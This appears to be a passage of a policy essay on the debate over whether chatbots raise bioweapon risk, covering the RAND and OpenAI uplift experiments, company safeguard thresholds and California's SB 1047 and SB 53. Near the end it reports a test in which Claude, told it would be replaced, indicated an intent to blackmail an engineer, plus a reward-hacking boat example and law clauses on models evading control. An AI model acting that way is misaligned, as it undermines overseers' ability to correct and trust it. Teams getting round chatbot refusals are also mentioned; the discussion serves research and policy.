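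1a3orn's answer is a problem for anyone who wants to restrict open models in particular. Most questions a struggling attacker would ask a tutor are ordinary laboratory questions, which a safeguarded commercial model will answer. If the danger comes from ordinary help, keeping weights private won't remove it unless companies also stop their models from teaching biology. The author favoured checking the identity of people who use closed models and blocking overtly dangerous answers, which would address only part of the danger. The author also considered the proposed insurance modest, while 1a3orn thought it amounted to a ban and that a similar rule in 1995 would have prevented the release of nearly all free software.

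Another SecureBio employee accepted that none of the papers showed that current models increase the risk, but said that biosecurity researchers have reasons for concern that they consider too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn replied that people who ask for laws on the basis of secret information have to be above reproach in the evidence they do show. Both points are fair, but outsiders still can't tell whether the unpublished evidence exists, and more careful citations would not solve that problem.

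A co-author of the policy paper also said that 1a3orn's criticisms of the biological literature it cited, and of how strongly it had made its case, were valid. So within weeks, people who favored restrictions had accepted much of what 1a3orn said about the evidence. They rejected the inference that future open models would be safe, but 1a3orn had not drawn that inference either.

In February 2024, soon after RAND and OpenAI had published controlled experiments, 25 researchers put the case more formally in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024). They asked how much open models add to the harm people could already do with closed models or existing tools such as web search, which they called the marginal risk. They looked at seven kinds of misuse, including bioweapons, cyberattacks and scams, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly assessed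 this risk. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations with a stake in open models, so critics of Open Philanthropy's influence could have questioned these interests too.

Kapoor and colleagues gave the clearest narrow reading of the evidence in the dispute. They asked for better studies rather than treating missing evidence as proof of safety, and they expected the risk to change as models and society's defences improved. They limited their framework to intentional misuse and drew no conclusion about AI systems acting on their own.

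### The charge that funders shaped the agenda

The argument about money had moved from footnotes to the press. In December 2023 Politico's Brendan Bordelon wrote that "a small army of adherents" to effective altruism was dominating how Washington approached AI. An anonymous biosecurity researcher in Washington, speaking to Politico, called the funders linked to the movement "an epic infiltration". VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* repeated both remarks in January 2024 and included reactions from people outside the movement.

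The researcher's complaint deserves some attention because it came from inside the field, but it is hard to assess because the researcher is anonymous. As quoted, it concerns money and access and doesn't mention any experiment, so it fits none of the three readings. Someone who believed it would probably be quick to adopt the credibility reading, though.

Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, rejected the idea that outsiders had fooled the government. He told VentureBeat that officials had been working on AI long before effective altruists "stumbled into Washington policymaking circles". A former official would naturally prefer this account, but it fits the long history of American planning for biological attacks, which gave officials their own reasons to listen.

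VentureBeat's article also shows how easily writers can conflate terrorists using AI with AI acting on its own. It described effective altruists as focused on catastrophe from future human-level AI, but illustrated their concerns with two people who were worried about harm by humans. Anthropic's head of security feared that criminals or hostile states would steal the company's model weights, and a RAND researcher thought malicious people might use future models to develop biological weapons.

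The people who responded often discussed whether AI itself threatened humanity, rather than whether people could misuse it. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, was asked about models falling into the wrong hands and said he did not think language models posed an existential threat. Dan deBeaubien, who led AI research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, said he didn't really lie awake worrying that "AI is going to take over". Neither answer is much evidence about whether a stolen model could help a terrorist.

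Yoav Shoham of AI21 Labs discussed only misuse, and doubted that model weights were "necessarily the key enabler of bad actors". He also thought that effective altruists combined thoughtful attention to responsible use with "less grounded fear-mongering". Frosst and Shoham both ran companies that competed with Anthropic, so they had commercial reasons to play down its warnings. Neither cited the missing control groups or any other weakness in the evidence. Frosst doubted that language models threatened humanity's existence because he didn't expect human-level AI soon, an opinion about the technology that didn't depend on that evidence.

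This confusion would have made it easy for a critic to mistake the bioweapon papers for the evidence for an AI takeover, point to their flaws, and dismiss both dangers together. None of the critics discussed here did so.

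## The RAND and OpenAI experiments of January 2024

Critics of the October 2023 paper on open models had asked for a comparison with people who used only the internet. RAND and OpenAI each published a controlled experiment with that comparison at the end of January 2024, within a week of each other. Neither reported a statistically significant benefit from AI. Both tested models from 2023 that have long been surpassed, so the results are a poor guide to the danger now. But they were the first controlled evidence that critics could cite against the people who had warned about bioweapons.

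### RAND's twelve teams

RAND had no obvious wish to play down the danger of AI-assisted biological attacks. Its chief executive had raised it with the Senate in March 2023, and that October Mouton, Lucas and Guest had reported that chatbots might help someone plan such an attack. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), they tested the idea with a red-team exercise, in which people play the part of an adversary.

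RAND's researchers formed 12 teams of three. Each team was meant to include a strategist, someone who knew biology and someone who knew chatbots. The researchers wrote four scenarios, each describing a group of attackers, its aims and its resources, and gave each scenario to three teams. Four teams, one per scenario, could use only the internet. The other eight could also use one of two chatbots, which RAND called "LLM A" and "LLM B" without naming the models. Every team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan.

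Eight specialists, half in biology and half in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored alone, then met for two days, argued over their differences and scored again. Mouton and colleagues multiplied the biological and operational scores and took the square root, because an attack that fails either biologically or operationally fails as a whole. A plan with a 5 for one and a 1 for the other therefore got about 2.2 instead of the ordinary average of 3.

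The internet-only teams averaged 3.52. Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher (p = 0.87), and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the chatbot made no difference, and both values are too high for the results to be statistically significant. Together, the eight teams with AI averaged 0.22 points lower than the internet-only teams (p = 0.64). The experts judged none of the 12 plans viable. The best plan scored 5.11, and the "satisfactory" range began at 7.

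The teams' accounts help explain the numbers. LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google, and one team said it "just saves time". LLM B answered more freely, but its users had to check its answers, and one team thought it might have slowed them down.

RAND also ran three teams outside the main comparison. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots. Although they had a chatbot, their plans ranked last and third from last among all 15. The third team was skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards and knew little biology, yet its plan got the highest score, 5.24. The researchers attributed this to diligent reading of published science rather than to the chatbot. The score is probably somewhat inflated, because only four experts scored the plan and they skipped the formal discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores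 by more than half a point on average.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether the team had a chatbot. That is plausible, but the experiment couldn't show whether AI helps beginners, the people Amodei and others had been most worried about. RAND had no inexperienced team working with the internet alone, so nobody knows how the two inexperienced teams would have done without a chatbot.

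### What so few teams could detect

The main comparison involved 36 people, but each team produced one plan, so it compared eight scores with four. Scores also varied widely between teams, from 2.99 to 4.32 among those with only the internet.

Mouton and colleagues wrote that they could have detected a difference of about 1.0 point, and that detecting one of 0.22 would have taken a sample ten times larger. The first figure overstates the experiment's sensitivity. Their published numbers imply that 1.0 is roughly the smallest observed gap that would have counted as significant. If a chatbot improved plans by 1.0 point, an experiment of this size would reach significance only about half the time. The improvement would have to be about 1.4 points for the experiment to reach significance four times in five, which is the usual standard.

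The same numbers give a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with AI to about 0.8 points better. A critic could fairly conclude that these chatbots did not turn such teams' poor plans into good ones, since adding 0.8 to an average of 3.5 still leaves a plan full of flaws, but not that the chatbots made no difference.

The researchers wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". They had not measured how far the models were from being useful, so they could not say whether planning an attack lay "just beyond" the models' abilities or would always be too complicated for them. They also had not tested laboratory work or models stripped of their safeguards, which were the main worry in the dispute over open models.

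Later work at RAND shows why the unmeasured distance mattered. On 31 December 2025 the organization published Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, whose title states nearly the opposite conclusion. The two publications don't contradict each other, since the second concerns newer models. Brent and McKelvey argue that flawed safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people supposedly can't get from written instructions.

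### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI published its experiment on 31 January 2024 as *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. Rocco Casagrande, who a month earlier had regretted the lack of a large controlled trial, co-wrote it. His firm, Gryphon Scientific, wrote the tasks and graded the answers.

The researchers recruited 50 experts with biology doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, while the rest had only the internet. Participants worked alone for up to five hours on five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Each task concerned a different biological agent, so that nobody would learn the whole process for any one agent. Graders who did not know which participants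 had used GPT-4 marked each answer out of ten for accuracy, completeness and innovation. The researchers also recorded how long people took and how difficult they found the tasks.

Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. The researchers saw no clear difference in innovation, time or difficulty. They concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, which was "not large enough to be conclusive".

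The design of OpenAI's experiment doesn't allow the conclusion that AI helps experts more than beginners. The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended. The researchers themselves said that the gain in completeness may have arisen because chatbots write at length, whereas people searching the web don't always note down every detail they find.

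With 25 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could detect only very large effects. The researchers also didn't know how large an effect would be dangerous. They found more hazardous material online than they had expected, including step-by-step methods. Because bioterrorism is nonetheless rare, they inferred that laboratory access and skill were more likely to be the obstacles than information, which was the only one of the three they had tested. A larger trial, published in 2026, put 153 novices in a laboratory.

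### The disputed correction

OpenAI's null result depended on the choice to apply a Bonferroni correction. If there is no real effect, a researcher who makes one comparison at the usual threshold has a one-in-20 chance of a false alarm, and one who makes 20 independent comparisons has a nearly two-in-three chance of at least one. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, so with 20 comparisons the threshold for each falls from one in 20 to one in 400.

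OpenAI's researchers compared the groups on several measures, task by task, and for experts and students separately. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, no difference was statistically significant. But they acknowledged in a footnote that if they had looked only at total accuracy, they would not have needed the correction and the difference would have been significant.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, soon attacked this footnote in his newsletter. He argued that the correction is meant for studies in which a scientist tests many relationships and reports whichever looks interesting. OpenAI, he said, had one obvious question from the start, whether a chatbot makes people more accurate, and so needed only one test. He thought the company had probably made an honest mistake, but that the mistake had led it to understate the danger and that readers should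 come away "more worried than comforted".

Marcus's main objection is a good one, and OpenAI's discussion supports it. The researchers noted that conventional statistics are designed to avoid false alarms, but that missing a real effect may be far worse when testing for dangerous abilities. The Bonferroni correction makes missing one more likely. But OpenAI did not report committing in advance to total accuracy as the deciding measure. Choosing it afterwards because it gives the striking result brings back some of the risk of false alarms that the correction is meant to reduce. As a remedy, Marcus proposed a larger study of experts with a single test announced in advance.

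Two of his supporting arguments are weaker. He pointed out that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and that five coin flips all come up heads only one time in 32. But the same people did all five tasks, so a group that happened to contain slightly better researchers could have led on every one. He also noted that on one task four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score, compared with one of the 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in six.

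OpenAI's experiment therefore gave suggestive evidence that an unrestricted GPT-4 slightly improved experts' written answers. Readers could in good faith have called the result null or significant, depending on which question they thought OpenAI was trying to answer.

### How people read the results

RAND's publicity went further than its researchers had. In its newsletter of 25 January 2024, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*, RAND restated the finding as a flat claim about what existing models were "not capable of". In its press release, it said that current AI did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack. Matthew Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 18 March that RAND's broad conclusion might be overstated, because its teams had only written plans, and that OpenAI's might be too, because its participants had only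 looked for information.

Walsh's discussion of misuse is a careful example of the narrow reading. In his article, he wrote that the findings "should not be considered conclusive", explaining that the same differences in score could have been significant with many more participants. He also criticized OpenAI's marking, which gave no credit for correct later steps to anyone who had missed an early one.

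Stella Biderman leads EleutherAI, a non-profit that releases open models. She had shared RAND's findings on LessWrong the day they came out, in a post now titled *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*. She too read the findings narrowly, even though they could have helped her make the case for open models. Her post reproduced RAND's summary, including the warning that nobody had measured how far the models were from being useful. One reader replied that the chatbots in the study had safeguards, so the result was more relevant to models kept on a company's servers than to open ones.

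DailyAI (2024), a technology news site, wrote that the January RAND study "confirmed" the sceptical view of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. But the LeCun post it quoted was from 2 November 2023 and concerned RAND's October report, so it was not a response to the January study. LeCun had written that a chatbot might save an attacker a little time compared with a search engine, and then asked, "do you know how to do the hard lab work that's required?" RAND's teams did no laboratory work, so their results could support only his claim about chatbots and search engines. A search for posts by LeCun about either January study found none.

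In the same article, dated 26 January 2024, DailyAI wrote that RAND's result "took some wind out of the sails" of effective altruists. This is a mild credibility reading, since it treats the result as a setback for a group of people as well as for a claim. But the article ended with a warning that it would be ignorant and dangerous to say that an AI smarter than people could not help bad actors. Six days later, after OpenAI's results came out, DailyAI wrote that there might be "some reason for caution after all".

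The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, drew the clearest conclusion about the credibility of the earlier warnings on 30 April. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024) described an "about-face" by scientists and the technology industry, quoted Amodei's Senate testimony as an example of the earlier alarm, and said that time had allowed "the alarmist dust to settle". ITIF wanted policymakers to take this as a lesson against regulating too early.

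Some of that criticism was fair. The more alarming claims of 2023 went beyond the evidence, and some people had proposed banning open models because of them. But Amodei had forecast what AI might do within two to three years, and an experiment on the models of summer 2023 could not disprove that forecast. "About-face" is also too strong for RAND. In October its researchers had raised a possibility and said that it needed more study, and in January they reported the study. ITIF did not mention loss of control, and it proposed instead to strengthen biosecurity rules that apply whatever technology an attacker uses.

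ITIF also quoted the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had set up. In 2024 the commission judged that language models did not significantly increase the risk that someone would create a bioweapon, another narrow conclusion. Walsh cited reports that employees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology were angry about the appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, to a senior post at its AI Safety Institute. They feared that his beliefs about existential risk would compromise the agency's objectivity. Walsh did not connect this distrust of someone who worries about loss of control with either experiment.

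Advocates also drew a narrow conclusion. In about April 2024, the Center for AI Safety's *Reassessing AI and Biorisk* accepted that critics of the MIT classroom exercise had made "a fair criticism", and that the new studies suggested current chatbots did not substantially increase the risk. It called these chatbots "not clearly a biosecurity threat", then turned to future models and to specialised AI tools for designing proteins and other biological molecules. The centre stated the unwelcome result plainly to its own subscribers, and the danger from more capable models had been part of the argument from the beginning, although a sceptic might see the turn to future models as changing the argument to avoid the evidence.

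Writing in the *Bulletin* on 12 September, Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) objected to headlines suggesting that sophisticated bioweapons were within anyone's reach. They argued that living organisms are unpredictable, and that learning to handle them through long trial and error is a greater barrier than obtaining materials. They called the risk from AI "hypothetical" and said that more recent studies were beginning to recognise this, but did not name RAND's or OpenAI's. They criticised "doomsaying" only about biology, a narrow reading that shows some impatience with the people who had raised the alarm.

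Many investors opposed regulation, but there is little evidence that they used the results against every kind of AI fear. In about March 2024, Lux Capital's *Democratizing WMD* argued against removing dangerous knowledge from models because doing so would cripple them for legitimate biologists. The newsletter called the security fears "real" and recommended spending on disease surveillance and public health. It cited neither experiment. In December 2024, Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published a commentary in Fortune headlined *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst*. The headline alone does not connect his view with RAND's or OpenAI's results, so it doesn't count as a reading of them.

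Of these statements, *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* comes closest to a full reading. It appeared unsigned on 7 February 2024 in The Batch, the newsletter of Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI. According to the item, "AI alarmists" had spread anxiety with disaster scenarios, "such as human extinction", that the technology had no clear way to bring about. It called OpenAI's finding "a welcome antidote". It also treated the null result as proof that GPT-4 was no more useful than a web search, which OpenAI had not shown.

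The February writer does use a bioweapon experiment to answer a fear of extinction. Whether that fear includes loss of control depends on how the writer thought extinction might happen. In a letter in The Batch (2023) the previous October, Ng said he had asked worried people how it might happen. Some described a bad actor making a bioweapon with AI, and others an AI system wiping out humanity inadvertently. If the February writer had only bioweapons in mind, the experiment was relevant to the fear, though too weak to dispel it. If the writer meant both, they were using a test of how well people research biology with a chatbot to dismiss a danger the test didn't cover. The writer never mentions AI escaping human control, so the item belongs with the credibility readings, as a borderline case. OpenAI's experiment can't be why Ng rejected claims about extinction, because he had already called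 them sensationalist in his letter, three months before OpenAI published.

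## Weapons scenarios in company policies and legislation

When critics began arguing over the RAND and OpenAI experiments, AI companies were already addressing the danger of bioweapons in their own policies. Anthropic published its first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. The policies were mainly about models that nobody had built yet, so a finding that existing chatbots gave little help with bioweapons did not contradict them. California's legislature then tried twice to address similar dangers in law.

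### How an if-then commitment works

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) explained the idea behind these policies, which he had helped to develop. An if-then commitment requires certain safeguards to be in place if an AI model has a certain dangerous ability. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays releasing the model or stops developing it. Companies can make these commitments voluntarily, or regulators can impose them.

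Karnofsky's worked example is a model that could advise a novice on making a chemical or biological weapon. The first step is to define the ability that triggers the commitment, which he called a tripwire and companies usually call a capability threshold. In the example, a model crosses the threshold if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggested that this might mean a better than 10 per cent chance of success for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.

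The developer then has to find out whether its model is close to the threshold. It cannot run the ideal test, an uplift study with a real weapon. Harmless laboratory tasks come closest, but most developers use less expensive tests, such as questions about biology. Answering these questions is much easier than guiding a novice through an attack, so a model that does badly on them is probably far from the threshold, while one that does well may or may not be close. Karnofsky recommended a margin of safety, with safeguards starting when tests suggest that the ability is near.

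If the model is at the threshold, the developer may release it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from extracting the dangerous advice. The developer must also store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even keep it.

Karnofsky wrote that he wanted "a relatively clear example", free of the commercial and legal aims that can affect a company's policy, so he invented a commitment instead of copying one. This doesn't explain why he chose weapons over, say, an AI system that escapes its developer's control, though he described the weapons risk as commonly discussed.

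Karnofsky's criteria for choosing thresholds give a better explanation. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) looked for abilities that might appear fairly soon, could cause enormous damage, were connected to a plausible threat and could be tested. Advice on making weapons meets all four criteria. He used Covid-19 to estimate the damage from a pandemic at trillions of dollars, and he could describe a demanding test for the ability. Two of his six proposed thresholds concerned chemical and biological weapons, two concerned hacking, one concerned persuasion and one concerned AI research.

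Karnofsky discussed loss of control mainly under AI research. If AI systems could do the work of a top company's researchers, progress might become so fast that models with dangerous goals of their own appeared before anyone was ready for them. He called this risk "speculative and highly debatable", but thought the stakes were high enough to prepare for it. He listed the ability to evade oversight among further possibilities. He was therefore open about loss of control, and his criteria gave him a reason to begin with weapons that did not depend on how frightening weapons sound.

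Karnofsky did care about winning people over, though. He wrote that opinion is polarised on whether major AI risks are imminent, but that people can adopt an if-then commitment without settling the question. Someone who expects the dangerous ability next year will expect the safeguards then too, while someone who thinks it will never arrive can expect to pay for little more than testing. Karnofsky thought the best models of 2024 probably lacked the ability, and cited RAND's January press release in support. He took the null result to mean that the condition had not yet been met.

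Such a commitment makes no forecast, so an experiment on a current model can't prove it wrong. But it does rest on an assumption, because the spending on testing and security makes sense only if the dangerous ability has a reasonable chance of appearing. Karnofsky described an experiment that could undermine this assumption. A human expert would play the part of a future AI system, advising novices over a chat service while they attempted harmless laboratory tasks. If the novices still failed, an AI adviser as good as the expert probably wouldn't help them much either. He said that similar experiments were under way, but that the details could not be shared publicly.

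Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had already adopted versions of the framework, so readers might suspect him of favouring it because it suited them. But he also argued that voluntary promises would not be enough and governments should regulate AI developers more strictly than the developers would regulate themselves.

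### What the companies could not rule out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, which it called AI Safety Level 3. The company's policy requires these safeguards for models that could "significantly assist" people with basic scientific or technical training in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 could do this, but wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it "could not rule out the need" for the safeguards and was adopting them as a precaution.

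Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the substitute tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic said in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold after all. It wanted to practise using them before they became necessary. Anthropic later expressed the doubt more directly in terms of the model's abilities, writing that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training.

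OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of dangerous ability and lists biology and chemistry first. A model is "High" in that area if it could give novices with basic relevant training meaningful help that enables them to create a biological or chemical threat. In June, OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected its upcoming models to reach that level. It also admitted that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon.

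In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the company treated the system as High in biology although it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted by Fortune (2025), said that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The company had not returned to lighter safeguards by August 2026, when it treated two new models as High in both biology and cybersecurity, according to its *GPT-5.6 August update*.

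Neither company had shown that its model would help a novice make a weapon, but each had lost confidence that it wouldn't, partly because models were now doing well on tests that earlier ones had failed. Some readers of the January 2024 experiments had treated a null result as proof of safety, whereas the companies acted because they couldn't rule out an effect. This approach makes sense when a missed danger would be far worse than an unnecessary safeguard. It is harder to defend when the precaution has serious downsides, as a ban on open models does, because someone can nearly always say that a danger has not been ruled out.

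Anthropic expected its safety filters to block some legitimate questions and to use additional computing power. These drawbacks are weak evidence against the suspicion that companies talk about dangerous models only to advertise how powerful they are, though a company might accept modest drawbacks for good publicity.

The new measures were also narrow. Anthropic's real-time filters, separate AI models that check the user's questions and Claude's answers, initially covered only biological weapons. The company's more than 100 security controls were mainly meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. It might also slow a model that tried to copy itself elsewhere, but Anthropic presented it as a defence against theft.

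*ChatGPT Agent*, a forum post published about a week after that product's release, criticized OpenAI for not mentioning misalignment when it described the product's safeguards. According to the post, OpenAI relied on "autonomy" as its main warning sign for misalignment but did not seem to measure autonomy. Another forum post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, pointed out that in 2023 Anthropic had promised to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic released Opus 4 without a public definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later revision had changed how the levels worked. The dispute shows that a voluntary commitment is weak because the company that made it can revise it.

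### Two California bills

State senator Scott Wiener had already tried to make such precautions mandatory. His bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed Wiener's narrower SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Both bills list weapons first in their definitions of harm, but also include other harms.

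| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Size of harm** | Mass casualties or, except for weapons, at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| **Weapons** | A model causes or materially enables the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | A model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing such a weapon |
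| **Cyberattacks** | A model attacks critical infrastructure, or gives precise instructions for an attack | A model carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight |
| **AI acting outside human control** | A model acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it | A model evades the control of its developer or user, or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight |
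| **Main duties** | Reasonable care, shutdown ability, yearly audits | Published safety plans, reports on new models, reports of serious incidents |

SB 1047's third clause was broader than loss of control. It would have applied to a misaligned system that broke the law on its own, but also to a system that a criminal deliberately started and left running. SB 53 addresses loss of control more directly, listing the evasion of control as a danger in itself. It requires developers to report a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Large developers must also explain how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will circumvent oversight.

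SB 53 covers less hacking than SB 1047, which would have applied to a model that gave a human attacker precise instructions. The corresponding clause in SB 53 applies only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, which seems to exclude a hacker who closely directs the AI.

The bills' introductory findings changed in a similar way. In SB 1047, the legislature described the danger of AI that was "not properly subject to human controls", but gave weapons of mass destruction and hacking tools as examples. In SB 53, it listed "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". The later bill is more explicit about loss of control, though it requires much less of developers.

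The history of SB 1047 suggests that advocates did not keep loss of control out of legislation. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes an early version of the bill that had separate provisions for weapons, cyberattacks and models acting autonomously. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, a June 2024 analysis for members, opened with a warning from AI company employees about loss of control and extinction. Nate Soares nevertheless thought the bill too timid. Newspaper readers may have had a different impression of the bill, because the CalMatters (2024) summary of what companies would have to test for mentioned attacks on computers and infrastructure and four kinds of weapon, but not a model acting on its own.

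SB 1047 also would not have counted harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without the model, and SB 53 has a similar exception for information publicly available in substantially the same form. Uplift studies make a similar comparison by using an internet-only control group. A weak uplift result could therefore help a developer argue that its model poses no catastrophic risk from weapons, although the model might still help an attacker by explaining public information well. The result would help little with the clause on evading control, because that danger doesn't depend on what the model tells anyone.

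### How the two sides argued about evidence

The legislature passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in the Senate and 48 to 15 in the Assembly, but Newsom vetoed it. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill chose which models to regulate by their cost and computing power, when a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. He would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI's abilities, and said that any California law must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

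Newsom's veto message did not mention bioweapons, RAND or OpenAI, although it reads at first like a judgment on the weak evidence for bioweapon scenarios. He also rejected outright the sceptics' position that there was no problem to solve, and wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He did not base his complaint on an uplift result or on loss of control, so the veto fits none of the three readings.

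In a reply published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked empirical evidence "patently absurd" and pointed out that some of the leading minds in AI had helped to write it. Their help shows expert support, but it isn't the kind of evidence Newsom had asked for. Newsom's objection to using computing power as a threshold does not seem to have been decisive, because SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 adds a revenue test for the heaviest duties and a yearly review of the definitions, but the larger change is that it mostly requires companies to disclose what they do.

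Kevin Esvelt addressed the uplift experiments in a presentation on AI and biological weapons to the Assembly's privacy committee on 27 May 2025, speaking for himself and not for MIT. In *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse*, Esvelt (2025) responded to reports that the uplift from AI was small by saying that this had arguably been true in early 2024. He said models had improved since then, and some did well on tests of expert knowledge. But he accepted that current models could give most malicious people only limited help, probably because the models still made too many mistakes and users had not yet learned how to get useful information out of them.

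If progress continued at the same rate, Esvelt expected substantial uplift within one to three years, or by May 2028 at the latest. Amodei had given the Senate a two-to-three-year forecast in 2023, so a sceptical legislator might have noticed that the danger was still forecast to be a few years away. Esvelt's forecast was more modest than Amodei's, though, because he did not predict that AI would supply every missing piece.

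In his supplementary slides, he acknowledged that his own 2023 study had no internet-only control group. He also wrote that GPT-4 had produced no significant increase in OpenAI's experiment, but that there was no significant evidence of equivalence either, which is the correct way to describe a null result. He asked legislators to consider whistleblower protection, safety tests with public reporting, and liability, and said that such rules could be limited to large companies. SB 53 protects whistleblowers and requires reports on risk assessments, but doesn't create the liability he suggested. His presentation did not discuss loss of control.

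The legislature's staff were less careful with the biological evidence. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that September, cited the one-hour MIT classroom exercise of 2023 as evidence in its discussion of biological weapons. The staff concluded that the exercise suggested "significant biosecurity risks" but did not mention there that it had no control group, which 1a3orn had criticised nearly two years earlier. Legislators who relied on this discussion would not have known that the evidence was disputed.

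The analysis discusses loss of control separately, with different evidence. Its examples include a system that learned to drive a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing a race, and a test in which Claude, told that engineers would replace it, indicated an intent to blackmail one of them. The staff noted that these were research settings and that experts disagreed considerably about the danger. They also quoted the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* on an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may prove unnecessary but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared.

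Industry groups were divided over SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, three other business associations wanted changes before they would drop their opposition, and Anthropic supported it. To meet objections, legislators dropped the requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. These changes made the law cheaper to comply with but left the clause on evading control in place.

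A search found no opponent of either bill who used a weak uplift result to dismiss loss of control. The bills also suggest that the 2024 experiments did not discredit loss-of-control fears among lawmakers in Sacramento, since the later bill contains more about loss of control than the earlier one. Laboratory findings about how models behave had accumulated in the meantime and may explain the increase.

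Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) described the law as "commonsense guardrails" that would leave room for innovation.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Legislators can also make biological weapons harder to produce without regulating AI. Laboratories routinely buy made-to-order DNA from commercial suppliers, and someone trying to build a virus might do the same. Suppliers that screen orders compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Karnofsky wrote that strict enough limits on technologies such as DNA synthesis could make these weapons infeasible even for people with expert advice. Esvelt told the committee that in one test of existing checks,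 36 of 38 suppliers had filled orders from a customer with a false affiliation and no good reason to want the DNA.

In 2026, California legislators took up a screening bill by Assemblymember Marc Berman. The bill adopts the September 2024 version of a federal screening framework, according to the California Legislature's analysis, *AB 1864 (Berman)*. Later federal revisions would not change the bill's meaning unless the legislature voted to adopt them. That would protect California's rules if the federal government weakened the framework, but the state would also have to legislate again to benefit from any improvement. The bill also defines benchtop synthesis machines, which let a laboratory make its own DNA and would not be covered by a rule limited to orders placed with suppliers.

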